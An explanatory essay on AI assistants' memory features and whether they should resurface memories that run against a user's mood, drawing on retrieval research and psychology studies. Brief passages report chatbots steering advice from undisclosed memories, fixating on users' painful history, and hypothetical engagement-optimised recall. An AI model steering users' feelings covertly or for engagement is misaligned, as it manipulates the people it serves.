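# Should an AI assistant bring up memories chosen to change a user's mood?

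## What does it mean for an assistant to bring up memories that run against a user's mood?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can keep a memory store, which is a record of what a user has told them, or notes made from it, that they can draw on in later conversations. After some months, the store can hold far more than one reply could use, so the assistant has to follow some rule, even an unwritten one, about which memories to bring up. One possible rule is to choose memories that run against the user's mood. For example, if a user feels like a failure, the assistant brings up one of their past successes.

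A user writes that they failed a job interview and that they "always" fail. The assistant's memory holds notes on four earlier interviews, two that ended in rejection and two that ended in job offers. Counting the new one, the user has failed three interviews out of five, so "always" is false, but they have still failed more often than not. The assistant can mention the offers, the rejections, all four interviews or none of them. It could be truthful in every case, but its choice could leave the user with a very different picture of themselves.

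### How a memory feature works

An assistant's language model does not learn each user's history. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, explains that the history is stored in files outside the model, and that by default the model can use only a limited "context window", typically the current conversation. A memory feature works in four steps. The system stores some information, later retrieves part of it, and places the retrieved text in the window alongside the user's new message. The model then writes a reply, which may or may not mention the memory. Selection can happen at every step, and the user sees only some of it.

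Claude already selects memories when it stores them. It saves individual topics as the user chats and by default leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religious beliefs, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users can opt in to having those subjects remembered, and they then see a notice each time Claude saves one; Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy. This could matter a good deal for the job seeker. Claude could store the rejections, which are ordinary professional context, but by default it would leave out that the user was ill during one of those interviews, which might explain the result.

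That selection follows a published rule. Selection is less visible when a system writes its own notes. A background process in ChatGPT condenses many past chats into an up-to-date account of the user, which OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes as a fix for notes that go stale. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a record reflects the system's interpretation of what people meant more than what they said. Two chats about job offers and two about rejections could become "has had two job offers" or "finds interviews hard". Either note would be fair, but whichever one the system wrote would limit every later step.

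At the second step, the assistant's software decides what is worth fetching. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT searches a user's history when that is likely to improve the answer, rather than for every response. Some filter like this is unavoidable when a user's history is large. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that the window of Google's Gemini 3 holds a million tokens (fragments of words), and that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Four short notes about interviews would easily fit, so lack of space would not explain why an assistant fetched only two of them.

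Google calls the third step "context packing", which means selecting suitable pieces of information and combining them into the model's working memory. Combining can also lose information, since a summary may keep the outcome of an interview and drop the circumstances. Venkatachary also lists ways the whole process goes wrong. The model may apply one fact about a person where it isn't relevant, which Google calls "tunnel vision", or miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner.

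At the last step, the model can mention what it has read or use it without saying so. In Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, recounts mentioning his separation once so that a chatbot would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot later blamed the divorce for his crowded schedule and for a bad day at work. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a user mentions money worries and asks for career advice weeks later, and the chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs without mentioning the memory behind the advice. In the interview case, the model might urge the user to apply again next week because it has read about the two offers, but not mention them. The user would have no way to know that the advice relied on those offers, or to question them as evidence.

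Companies have made parts of this visible. ChatGPT can list sources under a response, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Claude shows its searches of old chats on screen as they happen and links to the conversations it used. According to Google's instructions for an earlier version of Gemini's settings, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, the label for saved information sometimes appears by mistake. These displays show only what went into an answer, so a job seeker who saw links to the two offers would not learn that the system had passed over two rejections.

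### Which assistants have it, and does any select by mood?

The four best-known general assistants all have memory now. ChatGPT has had it since 2024, and in June 2026 OpenAI began replacing it with the stronger background process described above. Gemini builds a profile from past chats, and Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that Google has begun to let paying subscribers in the United States read and edit a summary of it. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, who can open, correct or delete each saved topic. Microsoft's Copilot app, updated in August 2026, can recall a user's communication style, favourite topics, goals and recurring tasks, and users can delete single memories or turn the feature off.

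None of the four companies' user guides lists a setting that selects memories by mood. OpenAI does not mention mood in its published goals for memory, which are to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current as time passes. The closest feature is a control in ChatGPT's memory summary where, according to OpenAI, users can give instructions on which topics to bring up and when. A user could presumably use this general-purpose control to ask for reminders of past successes on bad days.

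An assistant may bring up memories that run against a user's mood even if nobody has built a mood detector or a setting for it. A model that has all four interviews in its context window and reads "I always fail" may well mention the offers and skip the rejections, because comforting replies usually do that. The selection would happen at the fourth step, when the model writes the reply, so no list of settings would reveal it.

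### Mood and memory in people

People might want an assistant to bring up memories that run against their mood because they more easily recall memories that match it. Psychologists call this tendency mood-congruent memory. The match is in valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a memory or mood is, on a scale from negative to positive. In 1981, the psychologist Gordon Bower offered an influential explanation. He pictured memory as a network in which each emotion is a node linked to related ideas and events. When an emotion is active, activation spreads along the links and makes those events easier to recall. *Technology and Reflection* (Konrad, Tucker and colleagues, 2016) describes how a low mood makes failures and disappointments easier to remember. It also reports a view that the bias is useful, since someone frightened by a snake benefits from remembering earlier encounters with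 snakes.

On this account, we would expect the job seeker to say "always." The two rejections come to mind more readily than the two offers, so the user is judging themselves on a skewed sample before any assistant gets involved.

The effect has decent support. *Mood-congruent recall of affectively toned stimuli* (Matt, Vázquez and Campbell, 1992) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many experiments. Konrad and colleagues cite it, among other evidence, for their claim that the effect occurs in different settings and across a wide range of moods. Much of the early evidence came from patients or from people whose mood an experimenter had altered, so other explanations were possible. *Mood-congruent recall and natural mood* (Mayer, McCormick and colleagues, 1995) then reported the effect in ordinary people in their everyday moods, in three studies with 614 participants.

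A related idea, mood-dependent retrieval, has held up less well. It is the claim that people recall something better, whatever its content, when they are back in the mood in which they learned it. In *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval*, people learned one list of words while happy and another while sad, and later recalled about the same share of both lists in either mood. The experiment tested whether matching the moods at learning and recall helps memory, so its result doesn't count against the link between a sad mood and recalling sad content.

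People also recall memories that run against their mood. In two field studies, Parrott and Sabini (1990), in *Mood and Memory Under Natural Conditions*, found that people in happy moods recalled more negative memories from their lives than people in bad moods did. The studies compared students who had just received a good or a bad grade, and people on sunny or cloudy days. Greenberg and Meiran (2014), in *The role of emotional engagement and mood valence in retrieval fluency*, describe three laboratory experiments in which sad participants also recalled the happier memories. They also describe a study by Josephson and colleagues, who put some participants in a sad mood and then asked everyone for two memories. Most of the sad participants gave a happy memory second, and most of those said they had chosen it deliberately to counter how they felt. Improving a low mood is called mood repair,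 and these participants did it themselves, without software.

A sad mood brings up sad memories, and many people counter this by recalling happy ones. Whether someone manages this seems to depend partly on how low they are. The review *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder* (2012) describes another result from Josephson's study: students with few signs of depression tended to turn to positive memories after the sad mood set in, while those with more severe symptoms were more likely to stay with negative ones.

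Being absorbed in a feeling can also slow recall of memories that run against it. Greenberg and Meiran showed students sad and happy film clips, then asked them to recall a memory of the opposite emotion. Students told to experience their emotions fully took about 9 seconds, while those told to watch with detachment took about 4. The study was small, with ten people in each of its four groups, and a five-second delay is far from an inability to remember. Still, the findings together suggest that people who are deep in a mood, or depressed, are less likely to recall an opposite memory unaided. An assistant with stored notes doesn't have this difficulty. Whether people benefit from being given the memory is a separate question, which needs experiments to answer.

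### What counts as mood-incongruent resurfacing

Resurfacing means bringing an item from the memory store back into a conversation when the user did not ask for it. Mood-incongruent resurfacing means deliberately doing this with true memories whose emotional tone is opposite to the user's current mood, such as reminding a discouraged user of a past success. The definition excludes made-up successes and successes the user asked to hear about.

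Other rules could also bring up the two job offers, for different reasons. Relevance ranking orders memories by how closely they match the current conversation, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts. Representative recall picks good and bad memories in the same proportion as in the relevant history, so the job seeker would hear about equal numbers of offers and rejections. Engagement-optimised recall picks the memories most likely to keep the user talking or make them return, whether those are the offers or the rejections.

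You often can't tell from a single reply which rule an assistant used to choose memories, because the rules differ in how the choice changes with the user's mood. Suppose the same user, with the same four notes, had written in high spirits. Representative recall would return the same even mixture as before, while a mood-incongruent rule would switch from the offers to the rejections. Finding out which rule an assistant follows therefore requires varying the mood while keeping the history fixed.

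The practice can aim to change the user's mood or their self-assessment, meaning their judgement of their own abilities, character or life. An assistant can easily achieve one without the other. In an example that Greenberg and Meiran use for self-help, a researcher whose paper a journal has just rejected might cheer up by recalling either a recent acceptance elsewhere or a warm hug from someone they love. Only the acceptance is evidence about the researcher's work.

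In the interview case, a note about a happy weekend could make the user feel better while they still believed that they always fail. The two offers are evidence against that belief, so mentioning them might lead the user to give up "always" but remain sad about the job. Success is also measured differently, by whether the person feels better if the aim is to change mood, and by whether they judge themselves more accurately if the aim is to correct self-assessment. An assistant that mentioned only the offers could make the user overcorrect and think that tonight was a fluke.

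Mood-incongruent memories can also bring a good mood down. Suppose the latest interview had gone well and the user wrote that they "never" fail and would turn down every other interview that week. A mood-incongruent rule would bring up the two rejections. People do this to themselves, although it sounds unkind. Konrad and colleagues mention research in which students about to go into class recalled memories that ran against their mood, to be more level-headed around their peers. Their own web application, MoodAdaptor, worked in both directions. Participants wrote down 15 good and 15 bad memories and rated their mood three times a day for a month, and one version then had people in a good mood write about a bad memory. The researchers expected this to dampen the good mood at first but improve well-being in the longer run, because people might understand an old setback better when they looked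 back on it in a good mood.

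## Is ranking memories by relevance neutral about mood?

Ranking memories by relevance may not be a neutral alternative to choosing them by mood, even though the ranking rule doesn't mention mood. A message about failing an interview has a mood as well as a topic, and the software may select memories that match both.

### How similarity search works

Software usually ranks memories by similarity search. An embedding model, separate from the language model that writes the replies, turns each stored memory and each new message into a list of numbers. The software then gives the language model the few memories whose lists are closest to the message's list. *On the Role of Contextual Information and Ego States* (2025) describes a version in which the language model first writes a search query from the conversation, and the software returns the memories closest to that query.

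"Closest" usually means the highest cosine similarity. You calculate it by multiplying the numbers in matching positions, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A toy example shows how mood could affect the ranking. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about interviews and one for how gloomy it is. A note about a rejection might be (3, 1) and a note about a job offer (3, −1). A neutral message about interviews, (3, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with both notes. A gloomy one, (3, 1), has a similarity of 1 with the rejection and only 0.8 with the offer. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of them labelled "gloom", so the size of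 the effect depends on how much of the embedding reflects mood.

Some of what an assistant reads never goes through this search. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, drew on reverse-engineered accounts of leading chatbots. These accounts describe a lasting store of facts about the user and a short list of dated summaries of recent chats, which the software inserts without a similarity search. The language model then selects what to mention from those summaries.

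### Does a sad message bring back sad memories?

The claim that similarity search gives sad users sad memories is an inference from studies of other kinds of text. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by sending the same request, written in different moods, to the same memory store.

The most relevant measurements come from film reviews. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven embedding models released between 2021 and 2026. A simple classifier could tell from the embeddings whether a review was positive or negative, with up to 91% accuracy. Yet two reviews with the same sentiment were, on average, only 0.003 to 0.064 closer in cosine similarity than two with opposite sentiments. In the four models for which the paper gives a figure, sentiment accounted for 2% to 7% of the variation between embeddings. Moghadasi argues that this is because embedding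 models learn from pairs of texts on the same topic, and a positive and a negative review of the same film share a topic.

That pull is weak, but the raw numbers make it look weaker than it is. When Moghadasi tested three of these models on news articles, even topic, which they are trained to capture, produced a gap of only 0.02 to 0.08. When ranking reviews by similarity to a given review, all eleven models placed those with the same sentiment earlier than chance would predict.

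Similarity search also picks up the political leaning of the person asking. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, had a language model write 3,723 pairs of questions about news stories. The questions in each pair had the same topic and framing, but one leaned left and the other right. The collection they searched held equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The results shifted towards the questioner's side with all five embedding models and with an older method that matches words. Tang and colleagues would expect an unbiased system to return a similar mix whichever way the question leans. The same test would work for mood, with a cheerful and a gloomy version of each message.

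A third study, *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a weaker hint. The researchers removed the openly emotional wording from 8,030 short texts and searched them with 1,103 queries, each about one particular text. The search returned the wrong text 313 times, and in 107 of those cases the wrong text had the same emotion label as the right one. That seems like more than chance with eleven possible labels, but some labels may be more common than others. The queries also asked about past experiences and did not come from people in a particular mood.

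A sad message probably tilts the ranking slightly towards sad memories, which matters mainly when two memories are nearly tied. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the standard design "valence-blind". Its example is Generative Agents, a simulation whose characters run on language models. In that simulation, a good and a bad memory get the same priority if they are equally recent, important and relevant. The formula is blind in that sense, but a sad query could make the bad memory count as more relevant.

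Brian Del Rosario's complaint that his chatbot kept bringing up his divorce probably has a different cause. According to Hindustan Times, he told the chatbot he objected, but says it "wouldn't let go of it." Dupré identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* She also describes Chad Nicholls, who says that during about six months of obsessive use, ChatGPT fixated on painful moments from his youth.

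Similarity search is a poor explanation for Del Rosario's case, because a question about a crowded schedule is not close in meaning to a divorce. It is more likely that the software inserted the divorce into every chat as a standing fact about him. The chatbot also brought up his diet when he wanted restaurant tips for a trip, which suggests that it overused whatever it knew about him, sad or not.

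### What a correction for mood does to the ranking

Suppose a designer wants to counter the tilt. One simple way is to give pleasant memories a bonus, and unpleasant ones a penalty, when the user is low:

score = s + 0.7λv

Here s is the memory's similarity to the message and v is its valence, from −1 to +1. The 0.7 is the strength of this user's low mood, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer sets λ (lambda), the strength of the correction. If the user were in a good mood, the plus sign would become a minus.

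In this example, a job seeker's memory store is more varied than the earlier one. It holds two rejections, one job offer, a talk that people praised and a dinner with a friend. The similarities and valences are invented.

| Memory | s | v | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rejection | 0.82 | −0.8 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| B: rejection | 0.74 | −0.6 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
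| C: job offer | 0.71 | +0.9 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| D: praised talk | 0.55 | +0.7 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| E: dinner with a friend | 0.20 | +0.6 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

If the assistant uses the top two memories, it gets both rejections with no correction, the job offer and a rejection at λ = 0.2, and the job offer and the praised talk at λ = 0.5. A small correction therefore balances the pair, but a large one makes it as one-sided as the original, with two positive memories instead of two negative ones.

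Without a correction, the offer misses the top two by 0.03. Six of Moghadasi's eleven models had an average sentiment gap at least that large on one of the two sets of reviews. If memories behave like film reviews, the match in mood could be the only reason the second rejection ranks above the offer.

The formula selects the balanced pair for any λ between about 0.03 and 0.26, but that range depends entirely on these five memories. The formula has no term for balance. It also multiplies λ by the strength of the mood, so the users who feel worst get the most one-sided selection. If λ stays at 0.2 and the strength of the low mood rises from 0.7 to 1, the praised talk replaces the remaining rejection. If the mood stays at 0.7 and λ passes about 0.64, even the dinner, which has nothing to do with interviews, outranks both rejections.

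All this assumes that software can measure how a user feels and how pleasant a memory was. In *MemEmo*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems on extracting, updating and answering questions about emotional information, and on spotting contradictions in it. None scored above about 45% overall. A system like that might label a job offer a happy memory when the user had to turn it down and still regrets it.

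### Systems that already use emotion to choose memories

Several research systems use emotion to rank memories, and some rank a memory higher if it matches the current mood. *Emotional RAG* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that play fictional characters. GPT-3.5 rates each query and each memory from 1 to 10 on eight emotions, including joy, fear and sadness. The system combines the similarity of these ratings with the ordinary similarity of meaning and returns the top ten memories. Huang and colleagues wanted characters to show the right personality, and the results were mixed. On one dataset, the share of characters whose full personality type was correct rose from 34% to 47% with one model and fell from 50% to 44% with another. They cite the theory of mood-dependent memory, but their system implements mood-congruent recall, since it matches the emotion in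 the memory to the emotion in the query.

*Learn to Memorize* (2025) also proposes adding emotional similarity to the matching score. *Not Forgotten* (2026), which describes a memory for a humanoid robot head, instead uses a bonus for emotional intensity. The bonus grows with a memory's distance from neutral in either direction, so an equally intense rejection and job offer would get the same bonus.

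There is a reasonable case for matching the user's mood. *LifeSide* (2026), a test for AI companions, holds that a companion should understand why a user is sad, including whether today's event has reminded them of an earlier failure. An assistant that has read about two previous rejections may well respond more carefully to a third, even without mentioning them. Mentioning them isn't always harmful. *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025) warns that repeatedly raising bad events could make some users more anxious, but adds that some therapies revisit such events in a structured way to make them less distressing.

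The nearest thing to a test of which memories distressed users should hear is a benchmark built on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ENPMR-Bench*, worked with experts to decide which type of memory suits each unmet need:

- A user who is tired, hungry or in discomfort should get a preference, such as a favourite food.
- A lonely or rejected user should get a relationship.
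- A user who lacks confidence should get a past achievement or a relationship.
- A user who lacks purpose should get a goal, a strength or an achievement.

The benchmark has 11,846 memories and 1,872 short emotional-support dialogues, all in Chinese. The language model GPT-4o wrote each dialogue around one target memory that the user never mentions, and a system passes if it finds that memory. In one example, a photographer feels that nobody understands his environmental work, and the target memory is of a professor who appreciates it.

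Similarity search usually failed to retrieve the intended memory. The best embedding model ranked it in the top ten 46% of the time, and every model ranked it first less than 10% of the time. Replies written by the language model DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.33 to 4.38 out of 5 for empathy when it used the retrieved memories, depending on the embedding model, and 4.91 when it used the intended memory. Fu and colleagues also let four language models choose from memories on the right topic. The models picked the right type of memory about half the time, and just under 60% of the time when told to reason about the user's needs first.

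These results don't show that similarity search gives sad people sad memories. Fu and colleagues decided in advance that the supportive memories were the "correct" ones, so a system could fail by returning a happy memory of the wrong type. Systems often did this with lonely users, returning memories of achievements when the correct ones were about relationships. The memory stores also leaned positive. The instructions for generating them asked for twice as many strengths as weaknesses and twice as many achieved goals as unachieved ones, so sad memories may have been scarcer than in a real user's store.

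The empathy scores are also limited because GPT-4o assigned them, with two people checking a sample, and no distressed user read the replies. The scoring instructions included the user's unmet need and rewarded the use of personal memories. GPT-4o had also written each dialogue to fit its target memory and no other, which favored replies based on that memory. Experiments with people are needed to test whether such a memory would improve a real person's mood.

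### If no ranking is neutral, is correcting for mood any worse?

A defender of mood correction could argue that an assistant with a large memory store has to rank memories somehow, and every ranking favours some over others. Ranking by relevance probably favours sad memories when the user is sad. The defender could conclude that, since no ranking is neutral, deliberately favouring happy memories is no worse than ranking by relevance.

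The premises are plausible, but they only justify a correction as large as the tilt, which is much smaller than the argument suggests. The largest average tilt that Moghadasi measured was 0.064. Cancelling a tilt of that size between the second rejection and the job offer would take a λ of about 0.06, and the top two memories would then be the first rejection followed by the offer. At λ = 0.5, the correction between the same two memories is about eight times as large. A designer who wants a correction that large needs another reason for it, such as that it helps the user or that the user asked for it.

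Critics can also reply that who is responsible for a bias depends on whether someone intended it. A designer who raises λ has decided what discouraged users should notice. If a job seeker turns down useful interview coaching because the assistant mentioned only successes, that outcome follows from the designer's aim, whereas nobody intended the tilt in an embedding model. This difference shrinks once a company has measured the tilt, because leaving it in place is then a decision too. Even so, many people would judge a company more harshly for steering users' feelings than for failing to remove a side effect.

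The comparison is more mixed on predictability. A user who mentions interviews can guess why the assistant brought up interviews, but can't easily guess that it also estimated their mood at 0.7 and moved a rejection down the list. An outside inspector, however, may find the deliberate correction easier to predict than the accidental tilt. A company can publish λ and let others test it, while the tilt varied about twentyfold across Moghadasi's models and tests and could change whenever a company switches models.

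A designer could avoid much of this dispute by leaving the user's mood out of the search query. Where the language model writes its own query, it could search for "job interviews" and omit the user's despair. That should weaken the bias towards memories that match the user's mood without pushing the user towards cheerfulness. It might not remove the bias completely, because Xie and colleagues' search sometimes returned results that matched the emotion but not the event, even after they had removed the emotional wording.

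### What should a representative selection represent?

Representative recall avoids choosing a λ because it matches the mix of good and bad memories to the relevant history. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) reports a similar method for opinions, which widened the spread of sentiment among the top twenty search results by 21%. But a wider spread may not match the proportions in the relevant history, and a designer who wants to match them has to decide what to count.

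The balance of good and bad among the five memories in the table depends on that decision. The interviews include two bad memories and one good one. Counting the praised talk makes it two bad and two good, and adding the dinner makes it two bad and three good. The user's own claim is a sensible guide to which memories to count, since "I'm a failure" covers much more than "I always fail interviews." The assistant also needs room for more than two memories, because two can't show a ratio of two to one. It could simply say that the user has told it about two rejections and one offer.

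A harder problem is that the memory store may not resemble the user's life. Suppose someone has had five rejections and five offers. They told the assistant about four of the rejections because they wanted comfort or advice, but they celebrated most of the offers with friends and told the assistant about only one. A selection that represented the store would be 80% rejections, when rejections were only 50% of what happened.

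It is unclear how common this is. Min and colleagues note that many people who end up using chatbots for mental health support began with everyday questions and disclosed sensitive concerns only once they trusted the chatbot. The stored memories could therefore get sadder over time even if the person's life did not. An assistant that people use only for support would have the problem from the start. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ES-MemEval*, built a test set of this kind, with 401 emotional support conversations across 18 invented users. They found that retrieval made replies more factually consistent but had difficulty tracking users' changing states, so an assistant could also bring up an old trouble that no longer matters to the person.

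Accurate notes would not solve this. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memories, found that on average 84% of a user's memory entries directly overlapped with text in their history. This is evidence that the notes reflect what people typed, but it doesn't show what they never typed. Users may also edit the record. In interviews for *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), several participants wanted to remove negative conversations so that they wouldn't come up again, while one wanted to keep everything. After such deletions, even a representative selection of what remained would reflect the user's edits as well as their history.

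It is better for the assistant to try to reflect the user's life than just its stored memories, because "I always fail" is a claim about the user's life. But the assistant can count only the events it has stored. It can make this clear by referring to "the interviews you've told me about", and it can ask whether there were others. Asking brings back the original problem, because a person in a low mood is likely to think of other rejections before other offers.

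## Does being shown an opposite-mood memory help?

Showing people a happy memory when they feel low seems to lift most people's mood a little, at least for a few minutes. It may do nothing for people who used to be depressed, and it may make people who are depressed now feel worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from studies in which researchers asked people to recall or write about their past. The study closest to what an assistant would do is the month-long trial of MoodAdaptor, a web application by Konrad and colleagues.

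### What happened in the MoodAdaptor trial

The trial had 128 participants, most of them women, with an average age of about 25. At the start, they wrote down good and bad memories from the past year and rated how each event had felt at the time, from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). Each day, the software sent them text messages at random times to collect mood ratings on the same scale. After some of those ratings, it showed them one of their memories and prompted them to write two or three sentences about how they felt about the event now. They then rated their mood again.

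Konrad and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups and did not tell them that the groups differed. Each group saw only one kind of memory, and only when in one kind of mood.

| Mood before the memory | Memory shown | Memories seen per person | Average change in mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Happy | 6.2 | +0.75 |
| Low | Bad | 7.0 | +0.10 |
| Good | Happy | 11.9 | +0.04 |
| Good | Bad | 12.6 | −0.53 |

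The rise of 0.75 and the fall of 0.53 were statistically significant, and the other two changes were not. The rise was modest, since someone who started at 3 would, on average, still have been below the neutral point of 5. People gave the second rating straight after writing, so these figures don't show whether anyone felt better an hour later.

### How much of the gain came from the memory?

Low moods tend to pass, so someone who rates their mood at an unusually bad moment will probably give a higher rating a few minutes later, whatever they read in between. The trial lacked the ideal comparison group, one that rated its mood twice without seeing a memory.

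The next best comparison is with the people who saw bad memories in low moods. They had the same opportunity to recover naturally, yet their mood rose by only 0.10, a gap of 0.65 between the two low-mood groups. Konrad and colleagues did not test this gap, because their analysis compared people in low moods with people in good moods. The averages and spreads they report imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

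The 0.65 is the difference between seeing a happy memory and seeing a bad one, though, and an assistant would more often be choosing between a happy memory and none. If the bad memories lowered people's mood, they would have offset some of the natural recovery. For example, if they lowered mood by 0.3, recovery alone would have raised it by 0.4, and the happy memories would have added only 0.35.

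The same subtraction for people in good moods gives 0.57, which is almost as large. Happy memories may therefore have lifted good moods about as much as low ones. Moods ordinarily drift back towards the middle, which would have added to the gain for people in low moods and cancelled it for people in good moods. Konrad and colleagues conclude instead that memories regulate mood when they are opposite to it. The four averages are consistent with both explanations, but only theirs gives an assistant a reason to save happy memories for bad moods.

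Expectations could also have raised the ratings. Nourkova and Gofman (2022), in *Deliberately Retrieved Negative Memories Can Improve Mood*, report that people typically answer 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether pleasant memories help someone who feels bad. Someone who believes that pleasant memories help may give a higher rating after reading about a happy day partly because they think they ought to feel better.

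### Did it make people happier over the month?

Participants also filled in questionnaires before and after the 30 days on happiness, life satisfaction and psychological well-being (which covers things like purpose and personal growth). None of the three scores changed significantly. Among people who saw happy memories in low moods, the average scores rose by between 0.8 and 2.6 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

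The study could have missed a small benefit, since that group had only 30 people and each saw about six memories. Konrad and colleagues compare their result with an earlier month-long study of an application called Echo, whose users recorded events as they happened and looked back on them about 53 times each, and whose well-being improved. MoodAdaptor's participants looked back about nine times on average, which might explain the difference. But Echo did not choose memories to oppose a mood, so its success is evidence for looking back in general.

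It would be hard to show people many more memories by showing them only after low moods. In Konrad and colleagues' pilot study, only 13% of mood ratings were negative. They had already made the software more likely to show a memory after a low rating, but participants still saw only six memories.

### Can a low mood spoil a happy memory?

When people saw their happy memories, those in low moods used more negative emotion words when they wrote about them than those in good moods did (1.90% of words, against 1.16%). Konrad and colleagues call this "kill-joy thinking", in which a low mood leads someone to look for the bad side of a good memory. A job seeker reminded of an old offer might dwell on how badly that job ended, and might then find the memory less comforting the next time.

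The trial offers only weak evidence of lasting damage. The software asked people how they felt about the event now, so sad people may have described their sadness without thinking any less of the event. It also never showed anyone the same memory twice, so nobody could check whether a memory had become less pleasant. Among people who were shown happy memories when their mood was low, those who used more past-tense words tended to have larger falls in psychological well-being (a correlation of −0.45). But this was one of several correlations the researchers examined, and the group's average well-being did not fall.

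### What laboratory studies add

Laboratory studies also find that happy memories improve mood. Fernández-Pérez, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation*, pooled nine studies with 797 people. Happy memories reduced negative feelings by 0.92 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, and increased positive feelings by 0.70, a medium effect.

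These figures compare the same people before and after, so they include natural recovery. Procedures meant to be emotionally neutral also reduced negative feelings, by 0.43, although they barely changed positive ones. So perhaps half of the 0.92 came from the passage of time or from having something to do. This is a rough estimate, because the neutral and happy figures come from partly different studies.

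Happy memories also reduced negative feelings much more when researchers had first put people in a bad mood, for instance with a sad film, than when they had not (1.39 versus 0.57). A bad mood from a film clip is probably easier to shift than one from losing a job, so the larger figure may be a poor guide to how much happy memories would help a user who has had a terrible day.

One experiment in their wider review compared two kinds of happy memory. After a researcher had lowered their mood, 57 people recalled either an achievement, such as a graduation, or a time with someone important to them. The change in mood did not differ significantly between the two groups, but people who recalled an achievement felt more pride, and those who recalled time with someone important felt more love. If the only aim is to cheer up the job seeker, reminding them of the dinner with a friend might therefore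 work as well as reminding them of the job offers.

### People with depression

Fernández-Pérez and colleagues left out studies of people with depressive symptoms, who respond differently. The best-known evidence for this difference is a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Jutta Joormann and colleagues, described in *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder*. It compared people who were depressed, had recovered from depression or had never had it. The researchers put everyone in a sad mood, then asked them to write down happy events from their own lives.

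The three groups listed equally many events, of equal intensity and specificity, but only the people who had never been depressed felt better afterwards. The exercise left the recovered group's sadness unchanged and made the depressed group sadder (Chen, Takahashi and Yang, 2015, *Remembrance of happy things past*). In an earlier study, Joormann and a colleague also found no improvement among people who had symptoms of low mood but not necessarily a diagnosis.

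Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2010) note that distraction improved the mood of depressed people in these studies more than happy memories did, whereas both methods worked for the other participants. An assistant might therefore help some users more by suggesting a film than by mentioning a past success.

Researchers have proposed several explanations, with different implications for an assistant. Joormann and colleagues suggested that a happy memory can lead people to compare the past with the present. A depressed person who remembers a good year may notice mainly how much has gone wrong since, and then ruminate, repeatedly going over their feelings and the causes. An assistant that mentions the good year could easily prompt the same comparison.

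Chen and colleagues add an explanation based on effort. People tend to trust what comes to mind easily, and depressed people recall sad memories more quickly than happy ones, so they may conclude that the sad memories show what their life is really like. If this is the main problem, an assistant could help by finding the happy memories for them.

But Chen and colleagues think a more basic problem is that the brain's reward system responds weakly in depression, so they expect a happy memory to give little pleasure even if someone else supplies it. PsyPost's *new research suggests depression impacts emotional responses to autobiographical memories* (2021) covers a study by Kim and Yoon that fits this view. Depressed people in the study felt less happiness than others when they recalled their happiest memories. Kim and Yoon suggest that such memories may clash with a depressed person's bleak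 view of themselves and the world.

Researchers could separate the effort explanation from the others by giving depressed people notes about their own happy memories and testing whether the notes help more than unaided recall. The experiments above did not do this, so they don't rule out that an assistant could help where unaided recall failed.

Some of the evidence about depression is encouraging. Simply Psychology's *Positive Autobiographical Memories To Counteract Low Mood In Remitted Depression* summarises a 2024 study of daily life, which suggests that deliberately recalling happy memories when sad may help people who have recovered from depression. *Remini* (2025), a paper about a chatbot that helps loved ones reminisce together, cites a randomised trial of a brief therapy in which guided recall of happy memories reduced depressive symptoms. The guidance may be why recall helped, since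 a therapist can notice when a memory is making things worse and change course.

A memory may also affect people differently when they recall it on purpose than when it comes to mind by itself. Isham (2022) describes an earlier study of people who had recovered from depression but had poor mindfulness skills, meaning they found it hard to observe their thoughts without getting caught up in them. These people brooded more than never-depressed people after memories that came to mind by themselves, but not after memories they recalled deliberately. A memory that an assistant brings up unasked is somewhere between the two, because the user didn't choose it but can see where it came from.

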